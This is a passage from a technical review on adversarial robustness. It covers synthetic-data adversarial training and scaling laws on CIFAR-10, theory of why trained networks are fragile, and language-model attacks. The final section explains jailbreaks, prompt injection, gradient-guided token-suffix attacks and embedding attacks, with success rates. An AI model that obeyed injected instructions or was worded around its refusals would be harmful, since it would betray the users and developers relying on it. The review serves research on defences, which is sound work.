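All the classifiers in the table took the same amount of computation to train, so the extra computation went into the generator. Training EDM on CIFAR-10 takes about 480 hours of processor time on A100 chips, according to *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Adversarial training on the photographs alone stalls at about 55 per cent with this network, even though they contain enough information for at least 67 per cent. This is evidence against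 a data limit in that range of accuracy. It is consistent with a training method that makes poor use of its data, or with a mild computation limit that the generator helps to overcome.

### Whether outside data got in

The argument fails if the generator, the labels or any filter used other photographs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the generators and the labelling classifier were trained only on the 50,000 training images. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) confirms that the EDM generator that Wang, Pang and colleagues used was also trained only on these images. They needed no labelling classifier, because EDM generates images of a requested class.

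Wang, Pang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the one million that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They didn't filter their larger sets, so the 70.7 per cent figure doesn't depend on this step. *Raising the Bar* avoided filtering because it could bias the selection.

A smaller amount of outside information enters when researchers choose a generator. They usually pick the one with the lowest Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the difference between real and generated images using features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet. Choosing the best of eight settings this way adds at most three bits of outside information, far too little to explain a gain of more than ten points.

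Wang, Pang and colleagues compared two image generators on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with nearly the same training settings. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy was 21.6 per cent. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to 23.4 per cent, while adding a million from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3 per cent. The difference suggests that TinyImageNet has too few photographs for robust training, although the ImageNet generator may just have been better. Gowal and colleagues' gain on TinyImageNet also came from a generator trained on ImageNet, so it isn't evidence of what TinyImageNet's own images contain.

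### Knowledge built into the generator

The data-processing inequality does not account for one other source of information, the generator's design. Its designers chose an architecture and training method that suit photographs, and these choices reflect knowledge about images that did not come from the 50,000 examples. Such knowledge can replace examples, as the thresholding step did in Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli task.

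The comparison between generators fits this objection and the other explanation equally well. The Gaussian blurs helped by less than a point and the diffusion model by more than six, but the diffusion model may have brought extra knowledge about images or extracted more from the same photographs. It isn't obvious what that extra knowledge would be, because classifiers are usually convolutional too and so also have knowledge about images built in.

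Even if the objection is right, the missing ingredient would be knowledge about images in general, which people supplied without collecting any more photographs.

The inequality also assumes a learner with unlimited computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, redefine information for a learner that can run for only T steps. They consider all programs P that run within this limit and assign a probability to every possible dataset. They then choose the program that minimises

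|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data X once the program is known. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data, and it measures the structure that the learner can extract. They call the second term time-bounded entropy, and it measures what still looks random to the learner.

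By this definition, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues showed this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. They used a fixed rule to update each row 48 times, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under one rule the models learned the pattern almost at once, and under another they never made progress. Under a third they kept improving as training continued, which indicates a lot of learnable structure. A learner with unlimited time would gain nothing from these examples, because it could apply the rule itself.

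Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient learner, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy. If the labels of attacked photographs always depended on such a function, no efficient image generator could have improved robustness. Synthetic images did improve it, so photographs must contain structure that takes a lot of computation to extract but is not cryptographically hidden.

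Finzi and colleagues' theory explains why the gains don't contradict the data-processing inequality, but it doesn't show whether a better training method could learn the same structure directly from the photographs. They did not study robust classifiers, and epiplexity doesn't measure how useful the structure is for a particular task.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers on synthetic images and also makes their internal representations resemble those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, that diffusion model was the same EDM model that had generated the images, which suggests that training on the images alone did not give the classifier everything useful that the generator had learned.

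### A scaling law for adversarial training

To find out how far this approach can go, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and the number and quality of synthetic images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* involved 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations. For the main fit, they used eight convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights, and sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from three generators, and they varied the number of denoising steps in one of them to vary the quality. With rare exceptions, each network processed each image once.

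They fitted the results with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss on test images, combining errors on unaltered and attacked ones.

- A/N^α is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove. N is the number of weights, A = 6.69 and α = 0.24.
- B/D^β is the part that more training images would remove. D is the number of images, B = 9.89 and β = 0.23.
- E = 0.48 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many perfect images.

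For imperfect images, they multiply E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^(−0.28). Worse images therefore raise the final loss, and adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the fitted formulas to choose better training settings, and found that earlier networks had been too large for the number of images they trained on. A network less than a third the size of Wang, Pang and colleagues' best one reached 71.6 per cent robust accuracy with the same computation. With more computation, a network with 366 million weights reached 73.7 per cent, a record in 2024. It trained on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, along with one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

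The formula comes close to predicting the result of this run, which was not part of the fit. At the quality of the best generator, it predicts a loss of about 0.70, which corresponds to about 74 per cent robust accuracy. The term for network size contributes about 0.06 of that loss and the term for the number of images about 0.08. The other 0.56, four fifths of the total, would remain however large the network was and however many images this generator produced.

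Another network was trained only on synthetic images, so everything it learned about photographs came through the generators. It processed 300 million images once each and reached 71.7 per cent.

However, these two results may depend on information from outside the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A third of the different images came from the method of Kim and colleagues, which trains a second network to tell real images from generated ones and uses it to make each generation step more realistic. For CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues built this second network on top of a classifier trained on ImageNet. If Bartoldson and colleagues used the published version, their images contain some information from ImageNet. The effect is probably small, because a generator without this component gave similar results at similar quality. The 70.7 per cent result of Wang, Pang and colleagues doesn't have this problem.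 Bartoldson and colleagues note that Peng and colleagues then raised that figure to 71.1 per cent by changing the network's architecture.

| Synthetic images | Robust accuracy | Outside photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | None |
| 100 million from the older diffusion model | 66.1% | None |
| 50 million from EDM | 70.7% | None |
| 300 million from three generators, no real images | 71.7% | Probably ImageNet, through one generator |
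| 500 million from three generators | 73.7% | Probably ImageNet, through one generator |

### The predicted ceiling and the cost of reaching it

With infinite resources and perfect images, the formula predicts about 90 per cent robust accuracy. With images from the best generator in the study, the ceiling is about 84 per cent. The six-point difference is a rough estimate of what better images could add, whether from more photographs or a better generator.

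The ceiling is uncertain. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their runs gives E = 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87 per cent. The ceiling also assumes perfect images, which means extrapolating to an FID of zero from the best generator's 1.65. FID doesn't measure whether images are new, so a generator that reproduced its training set would also score zero.

Getting close to the ceiling would take a very large amount of computation. One training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. Adversarial training makes this number nine times as large, because the ten attack steps and the more complicated loss take as much computation as 27 passes through the network per image, compared with three in ordinary training. Halving the size term of the loss takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the data term takes 20 times as many images, so halving both takes about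 370 times as much computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times as many as their best run used, and 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform them. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit because human performance is so close to the highest accuracy the fit allows. If E were 0.47 instead of 0.48, reaching the same accuracy would take about a hundredth as many operations.

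The formula is more reliable for a closer target, such as 80 per cent. Reaching that with perfect images would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, four times as many as the best run used. With images from the best generator, it would take about 7 × 10²⁴, though rounding in the published constants could change this figure by a factor of three. Perfect images would therefore reduce the computation needed for this target about a thousandfold.

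Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found weak returns to computation. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the training time, with either a million synthetic images or none. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation grew as computation to the power 0.01. At a robust accuracy of 60 per cent, ten times the computation would add about 1.4 points. The returns were clearly better with the synthetic images.

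They also tried to reproduce a network by Gowal and colleagues that had 63.6 per cent robust accuracy. They followed the published settings and code but reached only 59.9 per cent. By their own formula, that shortfall is larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation, so details of the training method can evidently matter more than a large increase in computing power.

### Testing people on attacked images

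A ceiling below 100 per cent might mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network misclassified under attack. Three people and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then classified the unaltered versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images no longer showed their original class. In 39 per cent of these, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network, for example because a horse now looked like a dog. The others showed nothing clearly recognisable.

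On average, the people classified about 64 per cent of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they also classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5 per cent. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but the agreement may be a coincidence. People would probably misclassify some of the other 7,371 images. On the other hand, some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack, since they also misclassified some of the unaltered images.

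The human accuracy of 90.5 per cent comes from three people, too few for a precise estimate, and all three belonged to the research team, so they knew the dataset well. The attack was also designed to fool the network. One designed to fool people might have fooled them more often, so the 90.5 per cent does not measure human robust accuracy in the way that the 73.7 per cent measures the network's.

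Still, the experiment shows that the usual benchmark overstates how vulnerable networks are. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5 per cent and the people's estimated score to 96.5 per cent. Invalid images can't explain the remaining gap of 17 points.

It also reduces the number of errors that cryptographic hardness could explain. With a robust error of 26.3 per cent, the network can be guessing on at most 29 per cent of attacked images, compared with 42 per cent for the network that Carmon and colleagues trained on 550,000 images. If the 727 invalid images don't count as errors, the maximum falls to 21 per cent.

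### What the steep cost can and can't distinguish

In Bartoldson and colleagues' main experiments, each network processed each image about once, so D is both the number of different images and the number of images processed. We therefore can't tell from the term B/D^β whether a network improves because it has seen more variety or because it has trained for longer, so the large amount of computation needed for further progress isn't clear evidence of a computation limit. Wang, Pang and colleagues separated the two explanations by holding training time constant, and the gains nearly stopped after a few million synthetic images.

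A mild computation limit could produce such a curve. The formula implies that the number of operations grows roughly as the 8.5th power of 1/x, where x is the part of the loss that larger networks and more images could still remove. This growth is polynomial, so theorists would call the method efficient even though it would be impractical to run for long. Learning sparse parities with a fixed number of relevant bits is similar.

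The curve is also compatible with data becoming the limit at higher accuracy. The generators learned from only 50,000 photographs, so any information about CIFAR-10's classes that those photographs lack is also missing from the synthetic images. Adding more synthetic images then brings smaller and smaller gains, up to a ceiling that only better information could raise. The estimated difference between 84 and 90 per cent fits this account, as does the large benefit of the ImageNet generator on TinyImageNet.

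Finally, robust training may take so much computation because the algorithm is inefficient. Bartoldson and colleagues took the form of their law from research on language models, where training also brings diminishing returns without any attacker. Such a law describes only the methods tested, so it gives no lower bound on the computation that robust learning requires. Changing the generator raised robust accuracy from 66.1 to 70.7 per cent with no more classifier training. By Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, the same gain would otherwise have taken nearly a thousand times as much computation.

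## Networks that are fragile where robust learning is easy

Robust training on images may take so much data and computation because the usual methods are inefficient. Theorists have examined this possibility on simple tasks where a fast algorithm can find a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. Networks are often fragile on these tasks too.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The best classifier, for which *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gives a formula, checks only whether the input's length exceeds 1.15. It classifies every point correctly, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its output. One example from each sphere is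 enough to set the threshold.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, which changes neither a point's length nor its true class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A classifier that uses only length would make no errors under this attack at any distance.

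The explanation is partly geometric. In high dimensions, most of a sphere lies close to any region that covers even a small share of it. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of coordinates and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of at most 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives at most 0.23. The measured 0.18 is not far below this maximum, so the question becomes why the network makes any errors at all.

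A simpler network has hidden units that square their inputs. After rotating the input, it computes α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Training on 50 million examples produced such values. After training on one million, more than 300 of the 500 values were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. The sum at a random point depends mainly on the average α, so the incorrect values largely cancel. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards coordinates where α is too large.

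A million examples are therefore too few for this network and training method, although two are enough for a learner that uses only the length of each input vector. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples still appeared within 1,000 steps, because training reduced the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

A learner can do better without a built-in rule about length. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between training points to derive a classifier that is nearly perfect even under changes of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a learner can tell from the distances which points are on the same sphere.

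Geometry limits robustness much less on images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1 per cent of MNIST images that was 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary convolutional network was wrong on 0.7 per cent of images, but the nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. A network could therefore be much more robust on MNIST without a lower error rate.

### Random weights

Training starts from random weights, and a network with random weights is already fragile. The simplest example is a linear function f(x) = w·x with d random weights, where the sign of f gives the class. The length of x is spread over d perpendicular directions, so the component of x along w typically has a length of about ‖x‖/√d. Moving x by slightly more than that in the opposite direction flips the sign.

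With d = 3,072, √d is 55.4, so the change is about 1.8 per cent of the input's length. A CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 14 after the average pixel value is subtracted. A change of length 0.25, half the ℓ2 limit that Ilyas and colleagues used, is therefore enough for a typical random function. If the attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount, raising or lowering each as needed, about 0.006 is enough, compared with the usual limit of 0.031.

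*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) describes how theorists extended this result to deep networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first proof required each layer to be narrower than the one before. In 2021, Peter Bartlett and colleagues relaxed this to the very mild condition that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also showed that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example.

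Daniely's own proof covers convolutional networks and relies on symmetry. Rotating the input of a random network is statistically equivalent to drawing new weights, so he can fix the network and consider every rotation of one input. If the network puts a fair share of these rotated inputs in each class, almost all of them lie close to the decision boundary, for the same geometric reason as on the spheres.

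However, the d in Daniely's bound is the number of channels at each position, not the number of pixels. A colour photograph has three channels, and the bound implies nothing when d is that small. The results on random networks also do not show whether training removes the fragility.

### Why training can choose a fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. They studied networks with one hidden layer,

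N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where the sign of N(x) gives the class. The m training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each class contains at least a fixed share of them.

A robust network for such data has one hidden unit per training example, with a negative bias that keeps the unit off for all other examples. Near any training input, only one unit affects the output. Flipping the answer takes a change to the input of size proportional to √d, and no network can improve on this robustness by more than a constant factor.

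The proof that training leads elsewhere concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

1. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showed that the direction of the weights then converges to a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of the problem "minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i". Here θ contains all the weights and biases, and yᵢ is 1 or −1.
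2. At such a point, the weights of every hidden unit are a combination of the training inputs. Units with positive vⱼ add inputs from the positive class and subtract inputs from the negative class, and units with negative vⱼ do the reverse.
3. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the output on every training example is exactly 1 or −1.
4. The attacker adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and shrinks the result to get z = η·Σyᵢxᵢ. Subtracting z from a positive example can't strengthen any positive unit, and it pushes every negative unit towards switching on. With a suitable η, the output falls by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.
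5. The sum of m nearly perpendicular inputs has a length of about √(md), and η is of order 1/m. The length of z is therefore of order √(d/m), which is much smaller than √d when m is large.

Vardi and colleagues use d perpendicular inputs, half in each class, to illustrate the preference for fragile networks. The robust network has weights wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and biases of −1. The fragile network has weights wⱼ = xⱼ/d and no biases. Both output exactly 1 or −1 on every example, but the fragile network has about half the sum of squared weights and biases, so it is the better solution to the problem in step 1.

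It is also much more fragile. Each input lies at the point where all the other units are about to switch on. With d = 3,072, an attacker can take a positive input and add 4/d times the sum of all the negative inputs. This change has a length of 2.83 and switches on 1,536 negative units. Each contributes −4/3,072, which lowers the output from 1 to −1. The robust network withstands every change shorter than 27.7.

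For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. In a network with a hidden layer, the smallest such weights don't necessarily maximize that distance.

The theorem covers at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) examples, where p is the largest overlap |xᵢ·xⱼ| between two inputs. With d = 3,072, the limit is about 1,000 examples if the inputs are exactly perpendicular but only about eight if they are random. Vardi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond this limit. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92 per cent of the examples had an output close to the smallest output, and a single short perturbation flipped the answers on all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference.

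The result covers only robustness on the training examples, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended it to new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In their task, inputs form k Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. All inputs in a cluster have the same label.

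With k examples, up to logarithmic factors, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, provided it first fits every training example. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of length on the order of √(d/k) makes the same network misclassify nearly all of those inputs. A network with one hidden unit per cluster would withstand changes of length √d/8.

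There is enough data and computation for robust learning here. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is accurate and withstands input changes of size proportional to √d. This method uses the same training examples as the network and takes almost no computation.

The perturbation also depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so the same change, up to sign, fools every network that gradient flow might reach, on almost every input. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks without any cryptographic structure in the task.

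However, the theorem is of little use at the size of real images. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, the theorem's assumptions don't allow even two clusters until d reaches about 1.4 million. With much tighter clusters, where the standard deviation is 1/√d, they allow nine clusters at d = 3,072. But √(d/k) is then 18.5, which exceeds the robust network's guarantee of √d/8 = 6.9, so the proof doesn't establish a gap at that size.

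### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed what the hidden units learn in a similar task with exactly perpendicular cluster centres. They analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, starting from small random weights. The weights of every positive unit become roughly proportional to the sum of the positive cluster centres, and those of every negative unit to the sum of the negative centres. The network therefore behaves as if it had only two hidden units.

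The cost of averaging is easy to calculate if we ignore the noise within clusters and give each class half of them. The trained network's answer flips after a change of length √(d/k), because an attacker can weaken the match with all the positive centres and strengthen the match with all the negative ones at the same time. A classifier that picks the nearest centre tolerates any change shorter than half the distance between two centres, which is √(d/2). For d = 3,072:

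| Number of clusters | Change that fools the averaging network | Change that fools the nearest-centre classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 39.2 |

The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, or about 10 billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. But Li and colleagues observed the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters and d = 3,072.

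They also prove that more detailed labels solve the problem. If the network learns to predict the cluster instead of the class, its hidden units align with individual clusters. A classifier that adds up the resulting probabilities for each class then tolerates changes proportional to √d. A fragile network could also predict every cluster correctly, but gradient descent finds a robust one.

To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the first five CIFAR-10 classes into one class and the last five into another. They trained one network on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, and used both to choose between the merged classes. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to ℓ2 attacks. They got the same result on MNIST, where the merged classes were odd and even digits.

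A separate experiment retrained only the last two layers of a network that had already learned CIFAR-10. When the ten original classes were grouped under two labels, five to each, the weights matched all five classes in a group about equally well. With ten labels, each set of weights mainly matched a single class.

These experiments support the theory, but the ten labels also contain more information about each image, so the same improvement could occur if limited data caused the vulnerability. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels and still have almost no robust accuracy, so averaging across classes can't be the main reason they are vulnerable. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks may also combine many small, meaningful patterns within a class into one fragile feature.

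### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal had already conjectured that ReLU networks average their features. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proposes to prevent this by changing the activation function rather than the labels. For an input of length 1, the paper's polynomial ReLU multiplies a hidden unit's usual output by cosᵖ⁻¹(φ), where φ is the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Setting p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU.

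Suppose a class contains six perpendicular clusters. A unit that averages them has a cosine of 1/√6, or 0.41, with each centre. With p = 3, its response is a sixth of what it would be with a ReLU, while the response of a unit that matches one centre exactly is unchanged. This favours units that specialise. For cluster centres of length 1, Min and Vidal prove that the averaging classifier tolerates changes of up to about 1/√k, or 0.32 with ten clusters, and the specialised one tolerates changes of up to about 0.71.

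These proofs are about two explicit classifiers. Min and Vidal only conjectured that training finds them. Their partial analysis showed that units near the average direction move towards it when p = 1 and away from it when p ≥ 3, and their experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) that Min and Vidal have since proved robustness for polynomial ReLU networks under gradient flow.

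On MNIST, Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd digits from even ones. A larger p made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. The hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Raising p too far would stop training, because most units would hardly respond to any input.

### When gradient descent is too slow

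Most of these theorems describe where training ends up after infinitely many steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent may take far too long to get there, even when it converges to the most robust solution. Their task has two training points, −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and their network has two ReLU units. The most robust classifier puts the boundary at 0.

Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.1 away after a thousand steps, it will be about 0.05 away after a million and 0.025 away after a trillion.

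The midpoint between −1 and 1 is easy to compute, so the slow convergence comes entirely from the training method. An image network could also progress slowly because of its training method, so slow progress wouldn't show that robust learning was hard. Faster variants of gradient descent exist for linear models, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that the large steps these variants take can permanently switch off ReLU units in a network.

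Slow convergence also affects the negative results. Vardi and colleagues had to keep increasing the learning rate and train until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ to get close to the predicted solution. Training in practice stops much earlier, so theorems about the limit may not describe ordinary networks. Li and colleagues' analysis avoids this problem because it covers a finite number of steps.

### Superposition

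Another proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than n features, some must overlap. This usually does little harm when few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and the small disturbances add up.

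*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this with a small model from earlier work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. If the model stored all 100 with equal strength and spread them evenly, an attacker who changed all the inputs together could shift one feature's signal √5 (about 2.2) times as much as by changing that feature's input alone.

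The model uses more superposition when fewer features are active at once, so Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by choosing the training data. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a dip when features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so the model stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap was twice as high without adversarial training as with it.

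Superposition can't be measured directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity using a few features at a time. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image network, adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation limits. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions with smaller errors, which suggests less superposition. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351.

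The evidence from real networks is only that adversarial training appears to reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition directly and check whether robustness improved. Adversarially trained networks also rely less on fragile features, so they may have fewer features to store. In that case, less superposition would be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

### Network size

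If robustness requires less superposition, it may also require larger networks. In a related result from 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved, under certain assumptions, that a network needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, than just to fit it.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" shows that fitting n examples smoothly in d dimensions takes roughly n·d parameters, while fitting them without requiring smoothness takes roughly n. The bound applies when some of the labels are noisy and the network fits the data more closely than it could without memorising the noise. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million, ignoring constants. The number could be much lower if images effectively vary in fewer dimensions.

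Size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million weights, more than this estimate, but it still misclassified about a quarter of attacked test images. Prach and Lampert's certified networks also fitted the training images robustly. In the cluster task that Frei and colleagues studied, gradient flow leads to a fragile network at any width, so a large network is not enough on its own.

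### What follows for photographs

In the sphere and cluster tasks, simple methods learn robust classifiers from few examples, yet trained networks are fragile. Adversarial examples can therefore occur even when there is enough data and robust learning is computationally easy, so an image network's fragility alone is not evidence that robust learning on images is hard.

Training can be biased towards fragile networks even when robust learning is hard, so this bias is not evidence that robust learning is easy. On Degwekar and colleagues' main task, ordinary training would probably also produce a fragile network, but a better activation function or more specialised hidden units wouldn't make the pseudorandom function any easier to predict.

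Adversarial training gives some idea of how much of the vulnerability comes from the bias of ordinary training. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 71 per cent at the larger ℓ2 limit, using the same photographs. Most of the vulnerability of ordinary networks at that limit therefore comes from the choice of training method.

The implicit bias theorems of Vardi, Frei, Li and their colleagues concern training on unaltered examples, so they don't explain the errors that remain after adversarial training. Adversarial training may have harmful biases of its own.

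Unlike photograph classification, the cluster tasks also have a known fast method that is almost perfectly robust. Copying the label of the nearest example works on tight clusters, but on CIFAR-10 it would need far more images than anyone could collect. No other known method for CIFAR-10 comes close to the robust accuracy that simple classifiers reach on clusters.

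## Evidence from language models

Most attacks on language models take one of two forms. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers it despite being trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else, and the model follows them. Both resemble adversarial examples, but they are harder to explain by a shortage of data or computation because it is less clear what a robust classifier for text would be.

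An attacker can change a pixel in an image by 0.007, but text is made of separate tokens, which an attacker can only replace, add or remove. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues got around this by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, which can change gradually. The attack made some embeddings more than 1,000 times their normal length, so they also tested a version that capped the length. Ordinary users couldn't carry out either attack, because they can't enter embeddings.

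There is also no agreed measure of a small change. Deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the right answer, while pages of added text may leave it the same. Zaremba and colleagues therefore write adversarial training with a set T of allowed changes in place of a distance limit:

minimise over f: E [ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here f is the model and T contains every change that does not alter the correct response y. For images, the distance limit defines T in advance. For text, nobody can search T efficiently, so developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

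Finally, y itself may depend on policy. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In one case, an automatic grader failed an answer that contained only general information about plagiarism.

Much of the theory still applies once T and y are fixed. Degwekar and colleagues' hard tasks use strings of bits, so a computational limit can apply to discrete inputs. The bounds on training data by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri hold for any rule about which changes an attacker may make. But the measured distances between image classes have no counterpart for open-ended requests, so there is less evidence that a robust classifier exists for them.

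### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by turning language models into classifiers. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The six tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched. In the main attack, a search guided by the model's gradients chose ten tokens to add to the end of the text. The added tokens couldn't change the correct label in two of the tasks, and the researchers checked samples from the others by hand.

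A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token additions. The search tries very few of them, so its success rate can understate a model's vulnerability.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was more vulnerable than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words. More recent models show a similar pattern. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of trials and against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 per cent.

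Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked 200 training texts, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. With more rounds it fell below 5 per cent for models of every size.

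The researchers made the attacked examples by altering texts they already had, so this improvement required computation but no new labelled texts. As with synthetic images, the original data must have been sufficient, and an efficient method could use it. Neither a lack of data nor cryptographic hardness explains why these classifiers were vulnerable to this attack before adversarial training.

But the models became robust only to a narrow set of changes. When the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack.

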